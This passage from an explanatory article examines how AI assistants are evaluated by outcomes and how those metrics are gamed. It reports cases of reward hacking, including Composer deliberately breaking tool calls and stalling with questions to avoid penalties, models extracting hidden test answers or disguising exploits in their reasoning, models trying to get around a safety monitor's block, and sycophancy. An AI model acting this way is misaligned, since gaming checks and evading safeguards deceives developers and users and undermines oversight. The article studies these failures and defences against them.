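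People who used the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people who used either of the other chatbots. But they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group). They were also nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. A company that compared the chatbots only by ratings after each conversation would have chosen the sycophantic one. Similarly, in the thumbs data from Claude, users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

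Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the difference in satisfaction to the sycophantic style. But the effect was small (about 0.2 standard deviations), and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. Participants did not report spending less time with others. Sycophancy also had more opportunity than usual to do harm, because many of the topics involved a questionable action, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

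The reason for the drop in satisfaction is less certain. A statistical analysis suggests that friends and family became less satisfying because the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood. But the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbot, not how well understood people felt, so something else could explain the link. The results also come only from the chatbot's users. A survey of their partners and friends could show whether the relationships had changed or whether the users only saw them differently.

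### When few people report back

If only 5% of users report a result, recruiting 20 times as many people restores the sample size but does not make the people who reply typical. Suppose two versions of an assistant each advise 10,000 jobseekers, and 4,000 in each group find work. With the old version, 5% of people reply, whether or not they found work. The new version is friendlier, and 8% of those who find work write back to share the news, while 5% of the rest reply.

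| | Replies from people who found work | Replies from people who did not | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| New version | 320 | 300 | 52% |

The new version appears to have raised the success rate by about 12 points, but it has only changed who replies. Having ten times as many users would make the estimate more precise without reducing this error. An assistant could easily cause the error by building a warm relationship with its users, even if it told them nothing false.

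Paid trials lose far fewer people. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 84% of those assigned a chatbot completed all 12 sessions. The researchers kept the others in the analysis and used a statistical method to allow for their missing answers. The method assumes that people who dropped out would have answered like those who stayed and had similar recorded data. That assumption fails if, for example, people left because their relationships had suddenly got worse.

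It is safer to get results from sources such as exam boards or payroll records than to ask users for them. This requires consent and a way to match the records to the right people, and it works only where such records already exist.

### From code to downloads

Software development leaves an unusually complete record, much of it on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to follow AI's effect from the first lines of code to finished products. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work independently.

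| Stage | Output after adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% more |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 150% more |
| Projects worked on | 50% more |
| Releases (published versions) | 30% more |

These results come from activity records instead of self-reports, but the study was not a randomised trial. Programmers often adopt a tool at the start of a busy period, when their output would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, and comparing adopters with them would understate the tools' effect.

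The same method was also applied to products without AI. Commits rose sharply after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid service, but the increase soon faded. After people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits settled about 23% higher. The lasting increase was about 109% for the agents that work alongside a programmer, so a busy period around the time of adoption is unlikely to explain most of it.

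An increase in commits is compatible with the slowdown in METR's first trial, because a developer who works longer hours can make more commits even if each task takes more time. The tools were also newer on average, and the most active quarter of developers gained much less from agents than the least active quarter (62% compared with 217%).

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. In the model they fitted to the autocomplete data, each stage needs both the previous stage's output and human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. By their formula, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59% if human effort stayed the same. The model is highly simplified, but it explains how an assistant can be very good at one step yet barely change the final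 result.

The effect seems to disappear when the outcome measured is public use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase, and neither did downloads of new Android apps or Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

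This last step is the weakest evidence of cause because it compares whole markets over time without a control group. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than before. In the second case, a new app can succeed only by taking users from another, as with the applicants competing for 100 jobs.

Later outcomes are closer to what matters, but effects on them are harder to detect. The effect on releases is a sixth of the effect on commits, so a trial would need about 36 times as many developers to detect it if the two measures were equally noisy. Early measures change more easily, but some of that change may mean very little. For example, coding agents tend to write longer code than people do, which increases the number of lines even when the program does nothing more.

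## How outcome metrics are gamed

A rise in lines of code can mean very little even when nobody tried to produce it. Once developers reward a model for scoring well on a measure, training can also raise the score through reward hacking, in which the model exploits the checker, the choice of which tasks count, or the definition of a finished task. If the measure depends on what users do afterwards, the model can also raise its score by persuading them.

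### Passing the check without doing the work

A coding model usually trains inside a copy of a software project, which can contain information the model should not see. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the model may find the original fix in the project's history, change the tests, or write code that works only for the test cases it can see. These shortcuts let the model pass in ways the developers never intended, which is different from a test accepting faulty work by accident.

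Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives two elaborate examples of gaming. Cursor makes an AI code editor and trains its own model, Composer, for it. To create training tasks, Cursor deleted features from working projects and asked the model to rebuild them. In one task, Composer found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted function's definition. In another, it turned compiled Java files back into readable code to reconstruct an outside library's interface.

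Such behaviour can make a score almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model's trial submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

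| How the estimate treats detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates use the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the model did the work. But it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block some of them.

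### Keeping failures out of the count

A model can also score well if its failures never reach the checker. Cursor's "real-time" training of Composer in 2026 shows how this happens. Developers train most coding models on simulated tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so Cursor also trains on the reactions of real users. The training runs in a cycle:

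1. Cursor releases a version of Composer, and the editor records how users respond to it.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model to favour behaviour that earned higher rewards.
4. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing important has got worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

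The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day, and nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits persisting in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give sample sizes or margins of error, or say how long an edit had to survive to count as persisting.

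Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the instructions it uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, and so avoided the negative reward.

A simple scoring rule shows why this pays. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. A model with probability $q$ of success can expect

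$$q-(1-q)=2q-1$$

points from an honest attempt, which is negative whenever $q$ is below one half. A discarded attempt costs nothing, so breaking the call is better on every task where the model has less than an even chance. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Under the simple rule, a broken call would then lose 1 point, and an honest attempt would never be worse.

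The second exploit was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, which would otherwise have fallen steeply. It has not published the new formula.

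This exploit can raise the share of edits that users keep while users get less done. In a hypothetical case, a model receives 60 easy requests and 40 risky ones, and users keep 90% of its edits for the easy requests and 50% for the risky ones.

| | Edits made | Edits kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts everything | 100 | 54 + 20 = 74 | 74% |
| Answers half the risky requests with a question | 80 | 54 + 10 = 64 | 80% |

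The share of edits kept rises by six points because the model avoids difficult edits. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's published gain, but anyone using such a figure should also check how many edits the model makes.

Organisations can produce the same effect through ordinary accounting, much as the job-training centres did by choosing whom to admit. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an official audit of a United States benefits helpline, examined the agency's reported average wait of about 7 minutes in September 2025. The agency records a wait of zero for anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback. Callers who stayed on the line until someone answered waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour for it. The wait-time figures also left out about 25 million calls that ended without any service over the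 financial year. Still, the auditors found the agency's data accurate, and the helpline had improved, serving 65% more callers than the year before.

Buyers of AI assistants also choose which cases count. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a discussion among users of the customer service assistant Fin, one business reports that customers confirmed a solution in close to 30% of cases. It had filtered out customers whose requests it knew Fin could not handle. Such filtering is a sensible way to run a support desk, but it makes the percentage a poor guide to how Fin would do with all of the firm's customers.

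### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more to exploit, because the model can game every step from data collection to the reward. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, which helps reveal the flaw the model tried to exploit.

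Training on real work can make outcome metrics harder to game. A programmer whose code crashes will complain, and real work lacks the clues that reveal a simulation. On Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to earn a better reward.

Both reported exploits arose during training on real users. Cursor says that it caught the clarifying questions through monitoring, and it does not say that user complaints exposed either exploit. This is unsurprising, since a polite question looks like careful work to the user. Monitoring, in this case by AI agents, also exposed Composer's exploits on simulated tasks.

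Users can object only to what they notice, and Cursor usually receives their feedback within an hour of an edit, so a security flaw that surfaces months later would not affect the reward. The exploits happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model, but that is true by definition.

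Cursor is also reporting on its own product. It describes the exploits it found but has not published a comparison of how often models cheat in simulated and real-time training. Its claim is plausible for faults that programmers notice quickly, but it has not been shown to hold for other faults.

### Stopping at the definition of finished

A model can do real work but stop as soon as the result passes the check. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults, found agents substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting fix. For example, a server that keeps running out of memory will pass a check made a minute after a restart, but it will fail again. A later check would catch this, but the result would take longer to arrive.

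The definition of success may also include work that the assistant passes on. Intercom charges businesses that use its assistant, Fin, for each outcome. Under Fin's pricing rules, an outcome can be a "procedure handoff", in which Fin completes steps that the business designed to end with a human employee or another automated process. Fin may have saved the employee time, but the charge can apply even if the customer's problem is still unsolved.

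Most charges are for "resolutions", but the industry has no agreed definition of the term. Zendesk, one of Intercom's competitors, says the definition "varies wildly" across the market.

### When silence counts as resolved

Intercom's AI assistant, Fin, records a confirmed resolution if the customer says something like "that helped". It records an assumed resolution if the customer says nothing for 24 hours after Fin's last answer, so a customer who leaves in frustration without asking for more help counts as a success. Intercom charges \$0.99 for either kind of resolution, but nothing if Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

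Intercom does not charge when a customer goes silent after a clarifying question, because Fin has not given an answer. Intercom therefore earns more when a customer ignores an answer than when they ignore a question. Cursor's training created the opposite incentive, because Composer's reward made asking a question safer than attempting the task. Intercom's prices affect its revenue and not the model's reward, so they show what the company could gain if Fin guessed, but they are not evidence that it does.

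Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought in early 2026 that confirmed ("hard") resolutions are about 30 to 40% as common as assumed ("soft") ones. Well over half of Fin's resolutions are therefore inferred from the customer's silence. Most of these customers may well have got their answer, since few people bother to thank a support bot, but the count does not distinguish them from customers who gave up.

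At Zendesk, a language model evaluates a conversation after 72 hours without a reply. Under pricing tiers introduced on 18 May 2026, if the model classifies the problem as solved by the assistant, the case becomes a "verified resolution" and uses up part of the business's paid allowance. Otherwise it is a "contained resolution", which is free. The older rules, as Zendesk described them, also required 72 hours of silence and an AI evaluation for chatbot conversations, but they counted some automatic email replies as resolutions if nobody wrote back within 72 hours.

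With this check, a customer's silence alone does not lead to a charge. But the model reads only the text of the conversation, so a confident false statement that a refund is on its way may pass the check, just as it convinced the customer. Zendesk's published definition does not include an error rate for these judgements.

Returning customers reveal some of the errors. Intercom cancels the charge if a customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. Its rules do not mention customers who phone instead or go to a competitor.

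Staff sometimes see failures that the customer never reports. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a post by an Intercom client, reviews 40 conversations involving Fin. Fin had marked 16 of them as resolved, but bosbeest judged that it had not solved nine of those. Fin therefore solved seven of the 40, or 17.5% (the post itself gives 12.5%), rather than the 40% it reported. In the disputed cases, employees had replied after Fin did. Intercom had announced that it would not charge for such conversations, but later said that the announcement was a mistake and that a charge applies unless the customer asks for more help. One firm's 40 conversations cannot show how common the problem is, but they show how counting a customer's silence as a resolution can give an assistant credit for an employee's work.

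Public services have a similar gap in their records. According to MeriTalk's account of TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit of the United States tax service, only 290,181 of 635,684 live chats in 2023 and 2024 were marked "resolved". Poor data kept the auditors from determining the precise rate, and the tax service did not know why many chats had ended early. A silence rule would have counted some of the abandoned chats as successes. Surveys do not fill the gap. The Taxpayer Advocate Service found that those sent after phone calls miss many unsuccessful contacts, such as calls that cut off.

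### How persuasion returns

Like kept edits and reopened tickets, product returns and fault reports depend on what users believe. If an assistant tells a customer that a crackle in new headphones is normal, the customer will not return them. If it tells a tenant that a noisy boiler only needs time to settle, the landlord will not receive a fault report. In both cases the company's records improve even though the fault remains.

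If $F$ is the share of cases that fail and $D$ is the share of failures that users report, the company sees a complaint rate of

$$R=F\times D$$

Suppose 20% of cases fail and users report half of those failures, so the complaint rate is 10%. Better answers could lower the complaint rate to 8% by cutting failures to 16%. The rate would also drop to 8% if failures stayed at 20% but more persuasive answers led users to report only 40% of them. Reopened tickets, product returns and cancellations can fall for either reason too. A company can tell which happened only by finding out what happened to the people who did not complain.

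Some vendors earn money when their assistant changes a customer's mind. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists "a saved cancellation" and an upsell among the results for which a business might pay. An assistant can prevent a cancellation by fixing the customer's problem or offering a cheaper plan, but also by exaggerating what the customer will lose. Sierra argues that this pricing aligns its interests with those of its clients, but the clients are businesses, and the person trying to cancel is not a party to the agreement.

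To guard against part of this problem, Intercom runs an A/B test before releasing a new model and checks that soft resolutions rise, hard ones do not fall, and the ratio between them stays roughly constant. Reid said the aim was to avoid building a "deflection machine" that gets rid of customers without helping them.

Suppose the old model produces 1,000 soft and 350 hard resolutions, a hard-to-soft ratio of 0.35. If a new model drives away another 100 customers, soft resolutions rise to 1,100, the ratio falls to 0.32, and the check gives a warning. But a model that wrongly convinces people may receive more thanks as well as more silence. If it produces 1,100 soft and 385 hard resolutions, the ratio is still 0.35 and the check gives no warning.

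Reid also reported that slower replies almost always led to more resolutions at Intercom, including more hard ones, although the company had assumed that faster replies were better. He suggested that a delay may make people think the bot has done more work. He gave no figures, but if the effect is real, even an explicit "yes, that solved it" depends partly on the customer's impression and not only on the quality of the answer.

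This matters more when resolutions influence training. Reid said Intercom had built a model that predicts whether users would consider their problem resolved, and used its scores as one of several rewards in reinforcement learning. VentureBeat reports that Intercom later trained its answering model, Fin Apex, with rewards based on resolution outcomes. The company now reports confirmed resolutions for Apex, which is better than counting a customer's silence as a resolution. By Fin's own figures, Apex 2.0 achieves 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0, with 16.5% fewer invented statements. The drop in invented statements is some reassurance that the gain did not come from persuasive falsehoods.

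### Gaming a checker and flattering a user

Gaming a checker is usually easier to detect than flattering a user, because it leaves traces in the code. A developer can find an altered test file or a program that quits before the tests begin, and can run a second set of tests on the same work. A flattering conversation is harder to identify because it looks much like a helpful one and also leaves the user satisfied.

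Detecting exploits still takes effort. In the runs that *BenchShield* (2026) examined, agents did legitimate work before they exploited anything, so neither inspecting the start of a run nor checking the final answer was enough. Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough either. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes models whose reasoning hid or disguised the exploits in their code. One model correctly identified the tricks as reward hacking but claimed that it was using them to prevent reward hacking.

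Supporters of outcome signals point out that a checker is also easier to repair than users' judgement. Cursor changed one rule about broken tool calls, and the change applied to every later training run. But such repairs can go on indefinitely. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions that the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another point used the terminal almost exclusively. Cursor added rewards to counter such habits as they appeared.

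Developers can reproduce an exploit by running the same code against the same checker. How often a model cheats is less stable, and METR warns that it can depend on the wording of the instructions. Flattery is harder to reproduce because a person who repeats a conversation may respond differently the second time. Researchers can replay the conversation with simulated users, but they then have to show that real people would react the same way.

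A model that games a checker first deceives the developer, who may then release a worse product to everyone, while flattery directly harms the user, who may never learn of it. When a customer's silence counts as success, the customer is in effect the checker, so a single false answer can mislead both the customer and the business that pays for the assistant.

Learning to game a checker can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic found that models trained in ways that led them to reward hack could go on to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as cooperating with malicious people and trying to undermine oversight. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports the same pattern in a different model, with no rise in misbehavior in versions that never learned to cheat. A loophole may therefore be worth closing even if it looks harmless because it affects only practice problems.

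### Which defences work

Of the defences against gaming, making the test environment harder to tamper with has the best evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that such measures cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models did not need the exploits to do well. The most effective single measure was a stronger barrier around the evaluation, followed by limits on which files the model could reach. Exploits became much more common as tasks grew longer, especially at five linked steps, so results from short tasks may be too optimistic.

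*SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested layered defences on very long software tasks. Its designers attacked their own checks before use, blocked suspicious actions while the agent worked, and had another agent inspect some results that ordinary tests cannot judge, such as the quality of a user interface. Of 1,300 runs, 13.8% included an attempted exploit, and 10.2% (132 runs) delivered work containing a clear one. None of those 132 runs earned a reward. This is a strong result, but the counts exclude any exploits that both the defences and the later audit missed.

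Removing known shortcuts in advance helps, but *The Verification Horizon* warns that as models improve, they may find new ones that people did not anticipate. Instructions not to cheat are even less effective. In the experiments on coding models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, they delayed and reduced reward hacking during training but did not prevent it.

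Another approach is to allow for some cheating and limit its wider effects. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, as in Anthropic's, telling the model during training that the exploits were acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. The model still learned to cheat, so this approach does not make the score more accurate. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by other researchers that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

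Defences against persuasion have much less evidence behind them. The most direct one is to check a random sample of supposedly resolved cases, including silent ones, against evidence that the assistant's words cannot have changed, such as the payment record for a refund or the line tests for the internet provider. About 400 cases are enough to estimate the share of false resolutions to within five percentage points. One customer did this on a small scale by rechecking 16 of Fin's resolutions, which changed the apparent success rate by more than half.

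## Should outcomes be a training target or a separate check?

A company that checks 400 supposedly resolved cases against its payment records can use the results to train its next model, so that fewer customers wait for refunds that never arrive. It can also keep the results out of training and use them only to check whether its usual figures still measure what they used to. Training improves whatever the check measures, but it also rewards any trick that makes a case look settled. A held-out metric, which the developer uses neither for training nor for routine choices between versions, stays informative because the model hasn't been optimized for it, but it doesn't directly improve anything. If every candidate model misleads customers, the developer will learn this from the metric but still won't have a candidate that doesn't.

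### What happens to a test when a model trains on it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues for holding tests back from training. In its example, only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as the developer intends. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a slight change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass.

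If the developer adds the test to training, misaligned models will probably learn to pass it while staying misaligned, so a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer could instead test each finished model, throw away the failures and start again with another idea. Of 1,000 models made this way, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model that passes would have a 50% chance of being aligned.

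*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same site, objects that training on a test can also make more models good. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds}(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\text{odds}(\text{good})$$

Training on the test usually lowers the fraction, because more bad models pass, but it may raise the odds on the right by more. The first two rows of the table follow the original example, and the figures in the other two are invented.

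| What the developer does | Good models before testing | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Share of passing models that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the test back | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Trains on it, and models only learn to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Trains on it, and most models really improve | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Trains on a similar test and holds this one back | 30% | 90% | 30% | 56% |

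In the third row, the test is no longer useful as a test, but the developer has the best chance of a good model. The fourth row shows a less obvious problem, also mentioned in the reply. A test can lose some of its value even if the developer never trains on it, because training on something similar teaches models to pass both.

Holding a test back is also expensive. In the first row only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. Few companies could afford this with their largest models. The failed models are still useful if they show which ideas to abandon. But one team's ideas tend to share flaws, so a run of failures is also a reason to expect the next model to fail.

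The effect of training an assistant on an outcome depends largely on whether fooling the check is easier than doing the work. If developers have secured a test environment so well that models rarely find exploits, training on passed tests should mostly produce better code. An assistant can get a customer's silence much more easily by persuasion than by solving the problem, so training on that silence is more likely to resemble the second row.

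### Choosing the best of several versions

A developer who never trains on a metric may still release whichever version scores highest on it. OpenAI selected for user approval in this way when it chose its GPT-4o update partly by A/B test. Even if nobody games the metric, the highest-scoring version tends to owe its score partly to luck.

Suppose several candidate models complete about half of their tasks, and their true success rates differ with a standard deviation $\tau$ of one percentage point. A test with 600 tasks measures each rate with a standard error $\sigma$ of about two points. If $c_n$ is the average value of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's lead over the average candidate is

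$$\text{measured lead}=c_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{real lead}=c_n\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

| Candidates | Winner's measured lead | Winner's real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 0.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 1.1 points | 4.5 points |

Choosing the winner still helps, since it is better than average in every row, but four fifths of its apparent lead is luck. Retesting it on fresh tasks removes the overstatement.

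Fresh tasks do not help if the two points come from differences in how well the candidates fool the checker. The winner out of ten is still 0.7 points better at the work and 2.8 points better at fooling the checker. It will fool the same checker again on new tasks, so only a different checker can expose the problem.

Selection is still weaker than training. Choosing among ten versions that never learned from the metric can only find what one of them already does. Training scores a great many responses and adjusts the model along the way, so it can build up a trick that the model did not have at the start. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* acknowledges that developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so real selection carries more risk of overfitting than drawing models at random. It adds that overfitting to such scores is in practice a much smaller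 problem than overfitting to training data. Selection becomes more like training when each winner is the starting point for the next ten candidates, because small gains in fooling the checker can then add up.

Repeated attempts make a pass mark less reliable in the same way. If each bad version has a 10% chance of passing an audit and the results are independent, a developer who submits ten slightly different bad versions has a $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, chance of getting at least one through. An audit report should therefore state how many versions the developer tried.

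### Dividing the checks

Developers can train a model on some checks and audit it with others. Cursor does this in part, since it rewards Composer for users' reactions and then runs separate tests before each release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, gives more detailed examples. Some of the tests use jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data. OpenAI built two other tests only after Astra had finished training. In one, a second model has just blocked an action as unsafe. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the model meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in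 19%.

These tests concern security, but a developer could similarly audit for sycophancy, using kinds of pressure that never appeared in training. A test written after training cannot have been a training target, but it can resemble one, and OpenAI says that Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

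Each release decision based on an audit somewhat favors versions that happen to score well on it, so developers should replace audits from time to time. A retired audit can become training material. Scores from the old and new audits are not comparable, so the developer should run both on at least one version of the assistant to link them.

Delayed outcomes suit release reviews better than training, because they arrive slowly and in small numbers. A tutoring company might train its assistant on exercises with known answers. It could reserve the summer exam and the regular tests that students take without the assistant for reviews. If exercise scores rise while results on the unaided tests fall, the company should hold the release.

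Developers also have to decide beforehand which results will stop a release. Otherwise they may let good A/B results override a warning, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

### Testing a new version for approval-seeking

An audit can test directly whether a new version has become better at winning approval for bad work. The audit needs tasks with a reliable check that neither version has trained on.

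1. Both versions attempt every task.
2. The developer shows each response to a user, assigning users to versions at random. Users approve or reject the response before they learn whether it succeeded.
3. A checker verifies the results, and people recheck a sample of its decisions.
4. The developer compares the two false approval rates on the tasks that both versions failed.

Suppose that both versions fail the same 1,000 tasks. Users approve 400 of the old version's failures and 460 of the new version's, a difference of six percentage points. Treating the two sets of ratings as independent samples gives a standard error of

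$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{1000}+\frac{0.46\times0.54}{1000}}\approx0.022$$

or about 2.2 points. The plausible range for the true difference is therefore about 1.7 to 10.3 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the rise could be small or large.

The ratings are not really independent, because they come in pairs. Some failures, such as a wrong total at the end of a long and correct calculation, are easy to miss whichever version produced them. Comparing the two versions task by task takes this into account.

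| | New version approved | New version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version approved | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Old version rejected | 160 | 440 | 600 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

Only the 260 tasks on which the verdicts differ affect the comparison. If $b$ is the number on which users approved only the new version, $c$ the number on which they approved only the old one, and $n$ the number of tasks, the standard error is

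$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{260-3.6}}{1000}\approx0.016$$

The difference is still six points, but the plausible range narrows to about 2.9 to 9.1. Pairing narrows the range more when the two verdicts agree more often. If they agreed no more often than chance, the standard error would return to 2.2 points. If a few people rate many responses each, the calculation has to account for this, because one generous rater can add dozens of approvals.

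Comparing approval rates on all failures, instead of only the shared ones, can make a real improvement look like flattery. Suppose an old version has 500 obvious failures, of which users approve 20%, and 500 subtle ones, of which they approve 60%. Its false approval rate, the share of failures that users approve, is 40%. A new version fixes 400 of the obvious failures and changes nothing else. Users now approve 20 of the 100 remaining obvious failures and 300 of the subtle ones, so the rate rises to 53%. But the new version is better, and the number of approved failures has fallen from 400 to 320. On the 600 failures that both versions share, the approval rate is 53% for each.

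Even on tasks that both versions fail, a rise may occur because the new version comes closer to succeeding, rather than because it is more persuasive. For example, it might change 12 of 13 orders correctly when the old version changed only two. The developer can ask people who know the right answer to grade how bad each failure is, then compare failures of similar severity.

Approval on tasks where both versions succeed also helps explain a rise in approval of failures. If approval of failures rises from 40% to 46% and approval of successes rises from 80% to 86%, users like the new version more whether or not it succeeds, perhaps because it writes more clearly. If approval of successes stays at 80%, only failures have gained approval. The gap between the two rates has then shrunk from 40 points to 34, so a thumbs-up is weaker evidence that the work succeeded.

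### Reading approval and success together

Fully comparing false approval takes time, so developers will often start with average approval and average verified success. The table shows what each combination suggests.

| Approval | Success | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The remaining failures have become more persuasive | The model is better, or the tasks were easier | False approval on shared failures |
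| Rises | Falls | The model has learned to please instead of doing the work | The tone improved while users brought harder tasks, or the checker rejects good work | Both versions on the same tasks, with people rechecking the failures |
| Falls | Rises | The model games the checker and users notice poor work | The model admits failures and disagrees more, or its tone is colder | A second checker, and users' reasons for rejecting successes |
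| Falls | Falls | The model is worse | The tasks were harder, or a fault in the product slowed every reply | Both versions on the same tasks |

Running both versions on the same tasks rules out a change in task difficulty, which live figures cannot do, but the checker could still be faulty.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show how approval can fall without any measurable loss in the quality of the work. They tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with an "objective" persona that put accuracy before agreement, two personas that were sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the more sycophantic persona 8.7%.

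In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the personas. In another, 198 people used one for feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective persona less respectful and satisfying than the others, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between personas. The writing study had roughly 50 people per persona, so it could have missed a modest difference, and a language model graded the emails. Still, a developer who saw only the ratings would have rejected the most accurate persona without evidence that it made the emails worse.

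The study also gives a reason to keep checking for sycophancy when approval ratings stay level. People rated the sycophantic personas no higher than the baseline, so ratings could not distinguish the ordinary model from one that gave in almost every time.

Better tone is the innocent explanation developers will give most often for a rise in approval, and it needs its own test. *FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", so a model can comfort someone who deserves comfort without being penalized. With no special prompt, the most common sycophantic fault in every model was giving in to pressure, which occurred in 54 of 390 conversations for Grok 4.6 and 178 of 390 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a new version wins more approval with no rise in sycophantic faults, developers can fairly credit better tone.

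### What developers say they measure

In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and said it was adding such evaluations to its release process. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the system card for the next major model, describes the company's fullest published measurement of sycophancy. OpenAI scored responses to conversations typical of real use for sycophancy, and made it a training target by using the score as a reward.

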